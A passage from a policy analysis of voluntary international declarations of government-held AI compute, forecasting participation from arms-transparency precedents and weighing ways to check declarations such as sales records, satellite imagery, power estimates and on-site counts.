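Unlike the registers, Miotto's proposal is meant to help states reassure one another. He argues that governments won't let others inspect their military AI software because doing so could reveal its weaknesses, and that experts don't yet know how to verify such software reliably. He therefore suggests that states be open about the weapons that contain it instead. If a state starts flying AI-guided drones along a border, he writes, its neighbours may care more about why than about how well the software works.

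His model is the Vienna Document, but not its best-known parts. He passes over the yearly list of units and the observation of exercises, which he thinks governments would find too intrusive, and builds on its rules for defence planning, dangerous incidents and contacts between armed forces. States would voluntarily:

- share their budgets and research plans for military AI
- tell one another about new doctrines that involve AI
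- explain accidents, such as a drone that strays across a border because its navigation fails
- demonstrate new types of AI-equipped weapons to foreign officers

As evidence that this is feasible, Miotto cites 16 voluntary cyber security measures that OSCE states adopted between 2013 and 2016, including exchanging information on doctrines and reporting vulnerabilities. The measures show that rivals could agree on such steps before 2022, but not how fully they carried them out.

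He doesn't discuss data centres, although his reasoning could extend to them, since chips are hardware that a state can count without showing anyone its software. The Vienna Document's rules on defence planning already call for information on "major military construction programmes", which could arguably include a large military data centre.

A neighbour could also roughly estimate Norland's chip count from its spending plans. Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, including servers and networking. At that price, Norland's 12,000 chips would cost about $420 million. Pilz and colleagues consider their own cost estimates accurate to within a factor of three in nine cases out of ten, so a neighbour who saw that sum in a budget for military AI computers might conclude that Norland had between 4,000 and 36,000 chips.

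Miotto thinks governments are unlikely to update the Vienna Document itself soon, because of the war in Ukraine. The measures he borrows from it would be voluntary, although the document is politically binding.

### What governments told the UN's researchers

For UNIDIR, Puscas drew up ten possible confidence-building measures for AI. At the end of May 2024 she put them to delegates from a mix of countries in every UN regional group. None of the ten asks states to declare chips or data centres. The delegates scored each option from 1 to 4 for how politically acceptable it was and how much good it would do. The table shows some of the average scores:

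| Suggested measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Hold regular talks between armed forces about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish general information on how a state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Set up a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
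| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates were more comfortable funding training for legal reviewers (3.3) than publishing how their own reviews work (3.0). A declaration of military chips would reveal much more than an outline of a legal procedure, so the delegates might well have rated it even lower. This guess rests on small differences in a small survey, and Puscas warns that a larger group of states might have answered differently.

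Puscas also describes a voluntary reporting system that, like compute declarations, covers mostly civilian technology. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to fill in forms about their biological activities, but few do so regularly. Some lack trained staff, but she reports that unwillingness is the bigger and more lasting problem. States may declare no major changes while their biotech industries advance quickly, and agencies that don't coordinate can submit mistakes that look like concealment. Critics also say the forms are falling behind the science. AI hardware changes at least as fast, so a compute form would need frequent revision.

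Groups of government experts have kept the UN Register up to date since the 1990s, but a similar group for AI received the lowest score of any option in the survey. Puscas thinks some delegates feared duplicating other talks and that small delegations lacked the staff for another forum. The answers are from 2024, and some delegates gave the idea high scores.

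## What do the arms precedents predict about voluntary compute declarations?

The three arms agreements support several forecasts about how governments would respond if the UN invited all 193 member states to publish an entry like Norland's every year, and let governments with no AI chips of their own file a nil report. Two other reporting systems, one on biological facilities and one on military spending, can be used to test these forecasts. The probabilities in the table are rough judgements because the evidence comes from only a handful of systems.

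| Forecast | Chance, from the arms record alone | Chance, after the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 75 states would file in a typical year | 70% | 70% |
| Fewer than 30 would list any chips | 65% | 65% |
| Filing would fall by at least a third from its peak within 20 years | 65% | 45% |
| Most military and intelligence chips would be missing | 90% | 95% |
| In a serious crisis, the governments involved would stop filing or withhold detail, while most others carried on | 80% | 85% |
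| After a major state left, its main rival would stop within two years | 50% | 50% |
| After a major state left, at least four-fifths of the other filers would continue | 75% | 85% |

### Forecasts from the arms record

The range of 30 to 75 filers comes from the Register, which is voluntary and open to every state, as a compute register would be. The Register's recent totals of 65 to 79 include many copies of Arms Trade Treaty reports, and a compute register would have no such reports to copy. The number of filers could therefore be closer to the 31 or more states that reported directly for 2025. The Vienna Document's 95 per cent is a poor guide because its members have promised one another to report.

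Far fewer governments would list any chips. Few states report to the Register what they buy from their own arms industries, and many own too little AI compute to have anything to list.

Filing would probably rise at first and then fall, as it did in the Register. Diplomats would promote a new compute register when it opened, but officials would be more likely to forget to file once the people who had set it up moved to other jobs.

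Governments are most likely to omit military and intelligence chips. Even open governments keep their missile stocks secret, and a defence ministry's chip count is similarly revealing. Most governments would probably declare the supercomputers in their national laboratories, which they have often already announced, and leave out classified sites and cloud contracts.

Some governments would also omit chips they were not supposed to have. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through smuggling by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's total. It is unclear how many of these belong to state bodies, but a Chinese agency that declared any would help American investigators trace them.

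In a crisis, the address of a defence ministry's data centre could be as useful to an enemy as the address of a brigade headquarters. The war in Ukraine led both sides to hold back Vienna Document data, though Ukraine later sent its return. The war also led some of Ukraine's suppliers to report less. Governments further from the fighting mostly kept reporting, but they had promised to exchange data, and an invitation to declare compute would create a weaker habit of reporting.

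The least certain forecast is how a rival would respond if a major state left. Russia soon followed the United States out of Open Skies, but the American withdrawal had just ended Russia's flights over American territory. Retaliation would achieve less in a public register because anyone can read it.

Other states have less reason to withdraw, and most stayed in Open Skies. Seven months after the United States announced its withdrawal from the Register, more states had reported for 2025 than had reported for 2024 by a later date in the previous cycle. This is weak evidence that other states will keep reporting, because the United States had already missed the earlier deadline.

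### Biological declarations

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) declare civilian facilities, as a compute register would ask states to do. A laboratory that studies dangerous diseases to make vaccines could also help make weapons. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) lists what the yearly declaration forms cover, including high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease and vaccine plants.

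The treaty is legally binding, but the forms rest on a decision its parties made at a 1986 conference. That decision stated that the parties "are to implement" the exchange, whereas later conferences only urged or called on them to take part. Shearer, Potter and colleagues report in *BWC confidence-building measures* that governments disagree about whether such a politically binding decision obliges them to file. The forms therefore fall somewhere between the voluntary Register and the politically binding Vienna Document.

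Only 17 states filed in 1987, and the total did not pass half of the parties until 2021. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization* (2025) gives 105 reports for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024, about 60 per cent of the parties. Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's support unit, told a meeting in Geneva in August 2025 that 102 reports had already arrived that year, 14 more than at the same point in 2024. An automatic transcript from the United Nations (2025) records his figures:

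| | 2020 | 2025 (to mid-August) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that had never filed | 62 | 35 |
| Parties that filed by the April deadline | 39 | 67 |
| Parties that filed for the first time that year | 1 | 9 |

This growth is the main reason to doubt that a compute register would peak and decline. The support unit may have contributed to it. Since 2022 the unit has held 55 training events, which 1,888 people from 145 parties attended, and in March 2024 it opened a new online filing system. Nobody can separate the effects of the training and the filing system, or rule out other causes. Still, a compute register with no staff of its own would probably peak and decline as the Register did, while one with a similar support unit might not.

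The total of 113 is well above the forecast range, so a compute register could exceed 75 filers if it had the same support and several decades to grow. Regular participation is much lower: only 63 parties, about a third, filed every year from 2020 to 2025.

The record on missing information is less encouraging. About 65 per cent of the governments that had filed by mid-August 2025 let only other parties see their forms. A conference of the parties complained in 1996 that some forms were late or incomplete. Shearer and colleagues write that doubts about the forms' completeness and accuracy still limit their value. They also point to a lack of analysis.

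Few of the officials who fill in the forms read other countries' forms. At a workshop in 2024, Feakes's unit polled about 60 officials responsible for their countries' contacts with the convention:

| How often officials looked at other parties' reports | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 29% |
| Hardly ever | 30% |
| Sometimes | 34% |
| Regularly | 7% |

A declaration can reassure other states only if they read it. Intelligence services would probably study an American or Chinese compute declaration closely, but Norland's might go unread outside its region. The polled officials seemed to recognise this problem, since 77 per cent of those who answered saw value in discussing the reports together.

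Diplomatic deadlock has not stopped governments from filing reports. In December 2025 the parties' yearly meeting could not agree on its programme of work or even its rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), yet Feakes expected a record number of reports that year. Officials can routinely fill in a form while ambassadors disagree, which makes it more likely that governments outside a crisis would keep declaring their compute.

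### Reports on military spending

The UN Report on Military Expenditures is a voluntary system like the Register, and it covers information that many governments already publish at home. The General Assembly calls on states to report their spending by 30 April each year. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) gives these totals:

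| Year | Reports in the Secretary-General's yearly document | Including later reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 69 |
| 2024 | 57 | 60 |
| 2025 | 62 | – |

Three years are too few to show a trend, but the latest figure is 32 per cent of UN members, within the range forecast for compute. That is low given how little work the report takes. SIPRI has published a guide to help officials compile it from public budgets, and a government may send just one number. Armenia's entire report for 2024 is one sentence giving its total spending, about 549 billion drams.

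Most of the biggest military spenders, including the United States, China, Russia, India and the United Kingdom, were not among the 62 governments. SIPRI estimates that the first three account for more than half of the world's military spending. Secrecy cannot explain all of these absences, because the American, British and Indian governments publish detailed defence budgets. They may see no benefit in filing the same information again.

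Some of the reports are also less informative than they look. Australia filled in the UN's longest form but entered all 14.1 billion Australian dollars of its arms procurement under "other", leaving the lines for aircraft, missiles and ships blank. The UN's table shows nil reports from Kuwait and Liberia, though both have armed forces. These may be mistakes, but a nil report on AI chips would likewise not prove that a government had none.

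War also affects reporting. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had filed by July 2025, and Israel, which was fighting in Gaza, filed only a total. A government in a crisis might likewise replace its list of data centres with one national figure. That would hide the addresses but still give other states something to compare with the previous year.

Governments also keep reporting even though the largest spenders do not. Most of the 62 that report are small or medium-sized countries, and they evidently don't wait for the great powers to do so. This is the main reason to raise the estimated chance that most filers would continue after a major exit.

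### Seventy declarations, a tenth of the compute

Suppose 70 governments filed compute declarations, towards the upper end of the forecast, but the two largest holders did not. The reporting rate would be 36 per cent (70 of 193), but coverage would be far lower.

In the dataset of Epoch AI, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in May 2025 and China 15 per cent. That leaves a tenth for all other countries:

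coverage ≤ 100 − 75 − 15 = 10 per cent

The 70 states would reach 10 per cent only if they included every other country with AI chips and if companies' chips counted as well. A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records instead of a search for individual machines. It finds that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which raises the ceiling to 18 per cent. The table shows how much depends on these two countries:

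| Who files | Reporting rate | Maximum coverage, May 2025 shares | Maximum coverage, October 2026 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 states, without the United States or China | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| The same 70 and China | 37% | 25% | 28% |
| The same 70 and the United States | 37% | 85% | 90% |
| Only the United States and China | 1% | 90% | 82% |

China's share is the less certain of the two. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's figures for Chinese machines as lower bounds because China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. If China's true share is larger, the other countries' share is smaller. Counting by owner rather than location also changes China's share. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

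All these shares include private companies' chips, which governments would not declare as their own. Public owners had about 15 per cent of the performance in the dataset. If that proportion held in every country, 70 complete declarations would cover at most 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 per cent of the world's AI compute, or 2.7 per cent with the newer shares. The largest private owners are based in the United States, so the public proportion is probably higher elsewhere, and the real coverage could be a few points higher.

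Arms exports are more widely spread than AI compute. By SIPRI's figures, the United States supplied about two-fifths of the world's arms exports in the early 2020s, and no other country supplied much more than a tenth. If the two largest exporters reported nothing, the others could still declare about half of the trade, and some buyers would report their purchases from those two. If the American and Chinese governments did not declare the chips they hold, nobody else's declaration would list them.

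The Register can capture most of the arms trade even when most states do not report, as long as the large exporters do. For compute, a similar reporting rate would be nearly meaningless if the United States did not report.

### Where chips and weapons differ

The forecasts assume that governments would treat chips roughly as they treat weapons. AI chips differ from weapons in five ways that affect this:

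| AI chips | Effect on declarations |
|---|---|
| Companies own most of them | Easier to file, less useful |
| Users can rent them from another country | Harder to file, less useful |
| They are soon outdated | Easier to accept, less useful |
| Civilian and military users share them | Harder to file, less useful |
| Few companies make them | Easier to check, but harder for states under export controls to accept |

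#### Private ownership

Armies usually own their tanks, but most governments own few AI chips. Five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most governments' declarations would therefore be short, and a neighbour would learn little from them about how much computing power a government could use, because it could rent thousands more chips from those companies within weeks.

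Some projects don't fit either category. Epoch AI labels a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi "Public/Private". The Emirati company G42 is to build it and operate it with American companies. Unless the Emirati or American government reserved part of the campus, both could leave it out of their declarations in good faith.

#### Remote rental

The compute researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast on technology policy, that a missile has to be in its owner's physical possession, but someone in one country can connect to chips in another. If Norland's defence ministry rented 6,000 chips in Malaysia, it ought to declare them, but customs records would only show chips entering Malaysia.

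Such rentals can also be legal. Epoch AI leaves them out of its smuggling estimate and notes that American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips located abroad, with some restrictions.

Even the owner of a chip can be hard to identify. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, studied Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Even a host government that wanted to help might not know who was using the chips on its territory, in which case only the state renting them could declare them.

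#### Rapid change

A list of tanks is still roughly right a year later. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. For a state that kept up with this pace, the declared figure would soon be too low:

current holdings = declared holdings × 2^(months since the count ÷ 9)

Norland declares 18,000 H100-equivalents as of 1 January. If it kept pace with 2.5-fold annual growth, it would have about 26,000 when the form was due on 31 May and 45,000 by the next January. Many governments' compute would grow more slowly, since public owners' share of computing performance has fallen sharply since 2019, so their figures would stay accurate for longer.

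Rapid growth also makes old figures less sensitive. After two years at the same pace, Norland's holdings would be more than six times the declared figure, so that figure would reveal little about its current strength. A government that refused to publish this year's count might still agree to publish one from two years ago, which historians and analysts could use to check earlier estimates.

#### Shared use

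A battle tank has one purpose, but a national laboratory can use the same chips for weather forecasts and weapons research on the same day. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention handle a similar difficulty by declaring high-security laboratories as facilities and biodefence work as a programme. Governments could likewise list data centres by operator without describing individual computing jobs.

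This would make the form possible to fill in, but not easy to agree on. A science ministry willing to advertise its new machine might have to ask the defence ministry first if a tenth of the machine's time went to classified work. The entry would also be less useful to a neighbouring state, which would know the number of chips but not how many the army could use.

#### Few makers

Of the differences between AI chips and conventional arms, the small number of chip manufacturers helps most in checking declarations. Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's AI chips count chips from only five companies: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Nearly every government has to buy from one of them, directly or through a dealer, so estimates of their sales put a limit on what any state could plausibly hold, and no comparable total exists for missiles.

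China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Comparing the two countries' trade records needed no compute register, but it cannot show whether the buyer was a company or a ministry.

Relying on a few chip makers also gives some states a reason to hide their compute. The countries that control the supply can cut off a customer whose declaration alarms them, and this risk probably helped persuade Chinese owners to leave the TOP500 list. States with the least secure supply would therefore be the least willing to declare their compute, even though theirs are the holdings that rivals most want to know about.

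### The case for optimism

Early compute declarations would take little work, which removes one obstacle, but governments would still need a reason to file. A government with two data centres could find its chip numbers in its purchase records. The biological convention's forms, by contrast, require information from laboratories, health authorities and factories, and more than half of the officials polled by the convention's support unit spent at least two weeks on them. Yet the report on military spending is even simpler than a compute declaration would be, and only a third of states send it.

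Prestige could give states a reason to declare their compute. Governments rarely boast about importing artillery shells, but many like to announce AI projects. For example, Saudi Arabia had never reported to the Register by 2015. But the Saudi company Humain, which Epoch AI's dataset labels "Public/Private", has announced that its first AI data centre will use 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. States that are silent about weapons may therefore be more open about computing, which is the best reason to think that the forecast of 30 to 75 filers is too low.

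But prestige is a stronger reason to declare civilian sites than secret ones, and it motivates rising countries more than those falling behind. According to Epoch AI, Germany, Japan and France were once leaders in supercomputing but now have marginal shares of AI computing. Their governments would therefore gain less prestige from a yearly declaration.

The argument from habit has better support. Feakes told the Geneva meeting that the first report is the hardest for a state to submit, and described the growing number of first-time filers as a good sign for later years. A government that starts now, while its military has few AI chips, has little to expose. Starting after ten years of secret purchases would be much harder, since the first honest declaration could cause the alarm it was supposed to prevent.

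Early declarations might also settle definitions. Puscas gives the example of the OSCE's first cyber security measures, adopted in 2013, under which states could share lists of their national terms and work towards a common glossary. Compute needs shared definitions too, because the size of the American lead over China depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Twenty friendly governments could agree on a table for converting between units before the United States or China took part, although neither would be bound to accept it.

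Filing can also help the government that files. CBW Events, a publication that follows the convention's meetings, notes that preparing the biological forms can help governments carry out the treaty at home. A finance ministry filling out a compute form could similarly have to find out which departments are renting chips, and whether two of them are paying for capacity that neither uses.

Sceptics reply that voluntary steps can take the place of stronger ones. According to CBW Events, some parties to the Biological Weapons Convention see voluntary transparency as a distraction from formal verification, while others see it as a way to test ideas for it. The forms are probably not the reason the convention still has no verification system almost 40 years after they were introduced. The United States rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001 because of objections to the draft itself.

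A habit can also fade, as it has for more than half of the states that ever reported to the Register.

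## Which checks and incentives could make compute declarations more reliable?

Governments have weakened arms reporting by staying silent, leaving things out, keeping their activity just under a threshold, or no longer taking part. With compute, outside evidence can expose undeclared chips and sites split to stay under a threshold, because other people sold the chips or can see the buildings. It does much less to stop governments from staying silent or quitting, because those choices depend on what they gain by reporting.

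Most research on checking AI hardware assumes a stricter agreement that limits how states train AI models. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking what declared chips do from making sure nobody has large undeclared clusters. Checking a compute register would not require knowing what the chips are doing, which removes much of the hardest work. But the register's readers would need to know which chips serve a government, which would not be necessary for a limit on everyone's chips.

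### Sales and export records

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make AI chips, whereas secret data centres may be hard to find, and several small sites can increasingly work together as one.

Sales records can show who bought how many chips of which model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would collect several years of these records from chip makers, server builders and distributors, and let foreign inspectors check samples. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through traceable channels.

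Outsiders don't have those records today. Epoch AI bases its sales totals on financial reports and analysts' estimates because companies often don't disclose exact figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but they still expect about a million to be unaccounted for. That is more than 50 times what Norland declares at Eastmere.

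A government could evade this check by buying chips through a private company, using smugglers or renting compute. A country with its own chip makers could also keep their sales records secret.

### Satellite images

Outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) treats buildings there as operational partly because spinning fans left coloured streaks in the images and cars were parked outside.

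This works well for large sites but badly for small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Above that size a data centre usually needs cooling towers, which only 3 per cent of smaller American commercial buildings have. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They cite a test in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

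Analysts also misjudge big sites. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment but can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's database probably still misses more than half of the world's AI compute, and its coverage of China is thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses the data, counted 86 sites, three of them in China.

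A government could hide a data center underground, inside a factory or even on the seabed, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers the seabed less likely than the other two. Large clusters need frequent repairs by hand. Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

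Those are the methods of a government breaking a treaty. A government that only wants to leave a site off a voluntary form can build it in plain view, because satellite images don't show who uses the chips. Scher and Thiergart add that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

### Power and cooling

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat, so both the power supply and the cooling equipment show roughly how much hardware a building can run. Epoch AI estimates the cooling capacity of each unit from features such as the number and size of its fans, then calculates:

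IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computers themselves use, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time.

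Electricity records are more direct, but a foreign analyst needs the utility's co-operation to see them. A government could also falsify them, generate its own power, or put the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, which is why Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes power meters that detect tampering and report their readings remotely. These could be added to existing hardware, but the host would have to let someone install them.

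### Checking Eastmere's declaration

Norland declares 12,000 chips at Eastmere, worth 18,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5 for each chip. Suppose it also names the model, which uses 1,000 watts, and lets a neighbour see that the site draws 20 MW on average over a year. The neighbour can work backwards using Epoch AI's typical ratios:

1. **Capacity.** Data centres use on average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, so Eastmere's is between 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 MW and 20 ÷ 0.6 = 33.3 MW.
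2. **IT power.** The whole facility needs 20 to 50 per cent more power than its computers, which gives between 25 ÷ 1.5 = 16.7 MW and 33.3 ÷ 1.2 = 27.8 MW.
3. **Chips.** Servers and networks raise the power needed for each chip by a factor of 1.74, to 1,740 watts. That makes 9,600 to 16,000 chips.
4. **H100-equivalents.** At 1.5 each, the site holds between 14,400 and 24,000.

The declared 18,000 chips fall inside this range, so the neighbour has no reason to doubt the figure. But 23,000 would also fit, so Norland could have left out several thousand chips without the check exposing it. It couldn't hide another 18,000 in the same hall, because the site would then draw at least 30 MW unless most of the chips stood idle. Satellite images alone would give a similar range, about 13,000 to 25,000 chips, if the cooling estimate were centred on the true value and had an error factor of 1.4.

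The calculation depends heavily on the model of chip. The table compares Horinger with two more of Epoch AI's estimates, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and *Google Omaha* (2026):

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | about 480 |
| Ulanqab, October 2026 | 221 MW | 123,000 | about 560 |
| Omaha, September 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | about 840 |
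| Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | about 2,290 |

If Norland did not name its chips, the neighbour would have to allow for anything from Horinger's Huawei chips to the mix that Google may have in 2028. The same 20 MW could then mean between 8,000 and 64,000 H100-equivalents, a range too wide to be of much use. Naming the chip model narrows the range from a factor of eight to less than two, so the model may be the most useful line on the form.

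A state also has the most to gain from lying about its chip type. If Norland named an older, less efficient chip, it could declare less total compute without contradicting its electricity bill, and only sales records or a site visit could reveal the lie.

### On-site counts

Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. A count is close to exact for the hall the inspectors enter, but it misses halls they don't know about. The host can also refuse the visit or show them only what it declared.

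Chips could also report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers in known places. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough and say most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research. The UN Scientific Advisory Board recommends starting with simpler methods, including self-reporting.

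Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology. Both methods fit a treaty better than a voluntary register. Under a treaty, an employee who reveals a hidden cluster exposes a violation. A state that leaves a site off a voluntary register breaks no rule, so an employee who revealed the site would only be leaking a military secret.

### Silence

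A tick-box that lets governments reuse their Arms Trade Treaty reports brought many of them back to the UN Register, so the easiest way to increase reporting is to ask for information that officials already have. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the EU, the United States and China have introduced self-reporting requirements for AI developers, but those reports would help little here because they mostly concern companies' models. Procurement records would be more useful, since a ministry that bought or rented chips must have paid for them. However, a register based on existing records would omit whatever they leave out, most likely classified purchases.

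Access to chips would be a much stronger incentive. The Board describes a scheme that would restrict large-scale compute to certified developers from participating countries. Baker and colleagues argue that checking how buyers use exported chips could replace some of the sweeping American export bans. A supplier could similarly offer easier licences to governments that file declarations and accept counts.

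This would probably bring in many reports from countries that import their chips. It would have little influence on the United States, which designs most of them, and less each year on China as Huawei's output grows. It would also discourage honest reporting, because a government that expects the supplier to object to military use has a reason to list its military's chips under the science ministry. Suppliers would have to promise not to punish truthful declarations, and after the sanctions on Chinese supercomputers many governments would not believe them.

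### Omission and split sites

Some governments would report more if fewer people could read their declarations. A members-only tier could include data centre addresses and operator names, while the public saw a national total. Members could also cut off a state's access to that tier if it stopped filing, which isn't possible with a public register.

With a private tier, however, researchers such as those at Epoch AI could compare only the total with their own estimates, and parliaments would not see the details. Most governments that file biological declarations already keep them from the public, so many would probably use the private tier for everything it allowed. Members would also worry about leaks, as Russia did when it stopped sending its data.

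Asking each government for a total across all its sites removes the advantage of splitting a large site to stay under a reporting threshold. If Norland divided Eastmere into three sites of 6,000 H100-equivalents, each would need only about 7 MW of IT power. Satellites don't reliably detect sites that small, so the split would avoid both declaration and reliable detection. The sales records would still show 12,000 chips, whichever buildings they went to.

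Scher and colleagues set their registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents for any networked cluster or set of chips, but they expect to need two years to register the smallest. A voluntary form with a threshold that low would burden many universities and laboratories to account for very little computing power. Reporting a national total with a much higher threshold would be easier, though governments could still argue about which agencies to include.

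### Exit

Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year's notice, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. States can leave a voluntary register without formally withdrawing, but governments could publicly promise to give a year's notice before they stop filing and to submit a final report.

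A promise to give notice before ending declarations would give rivals time to adjust and make a sudden stop more embarrassing. Nobody could enforce it, though, and Russia ended Vienna Document inspections without notice despite a political commitment to accept them. The promise might also put off governments that like the Register because they can stop reporting at any time. If computing power keeps growing as fast as it has, a government's last report would soon be out of date.

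Reciprocity probably gives a government a better reason to keep reporting. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path in which the United States and China first exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware, locations and capacities of the data centres. Other countries then voluntarily report in the same format.

Each member of a pair like this would learn about the chips that worry it most, whereas the UN Register began with everyone and offered little in return for reporting. But a two-member agreement is fragile because either member can end it by leaving, and these two have the most to fear from exposure. Other countries would see nothing at first and would have little say over the format. Twenty friendly states could agree much more easily, but they would mostly reassure governments that were not worried.

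### Would reliable checks drive governments away?

Many governments joined the UN Register because it required little and had no checks, so fewer would probably join a register with checks. How many would join depends on whether the checks need the government's consent.

Checking a state's compute declaration against satellite images and sales estimates leaves the state free not to report. Koopmanschap and Barten note that any state can use satellites without the target's co-operation, so a government can be observed this way whether or not it files a declaration.

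Filing could still become riskier than silence, because only a government that gives a number can be caught giving a wrong one. The register's staff could reduce this risk by publishing an outside estimate for every country, including those that don't file, and by letting governments respond before publication. The staff would need money and good analysts, since a mistake like the one about the Wisconsin building could put a government under suspicion for chips that don't exist. Publishing estimates for countries that don't file would put pressure on them, and diplomats might object to that, but researchers already publish such estimates about the arms trade.

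On-site counts and power meters need the host's permission. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that governments may see verification as a threat to their systems' security or as interference in their domestic affairs, and that even basic facts such as location and capacity can reveal other secrets. If a register required visits, it would effectively stop being voluntary, and most defence ministries would probably stay out.

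A register could instead allow visits only by invitation, as when Ukraine invited other states to observe its territory under the Vienna Document in 2014. Norland could then invite its neighbour to count the chips at Eastmere during a tense month and decline visits the rest of the time. Each invitation would make later refusals look more suspicious, so states would still face some pressure to accept visits. A smaller group of states could commit to accepting visits without requiring the same of everyone else.

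Some governments would still refuse to file if anyone compared their figures with outside evidence. Losing reports from those that planned to send false numbers would not matter. Others would be honest but afraid of revealing how little compute they have, and their reports would have been useful. Letting these honest governments give only a national total, or figures that are two years old, would persuade some of them to file, but their neighbours would learn less about their current compute.
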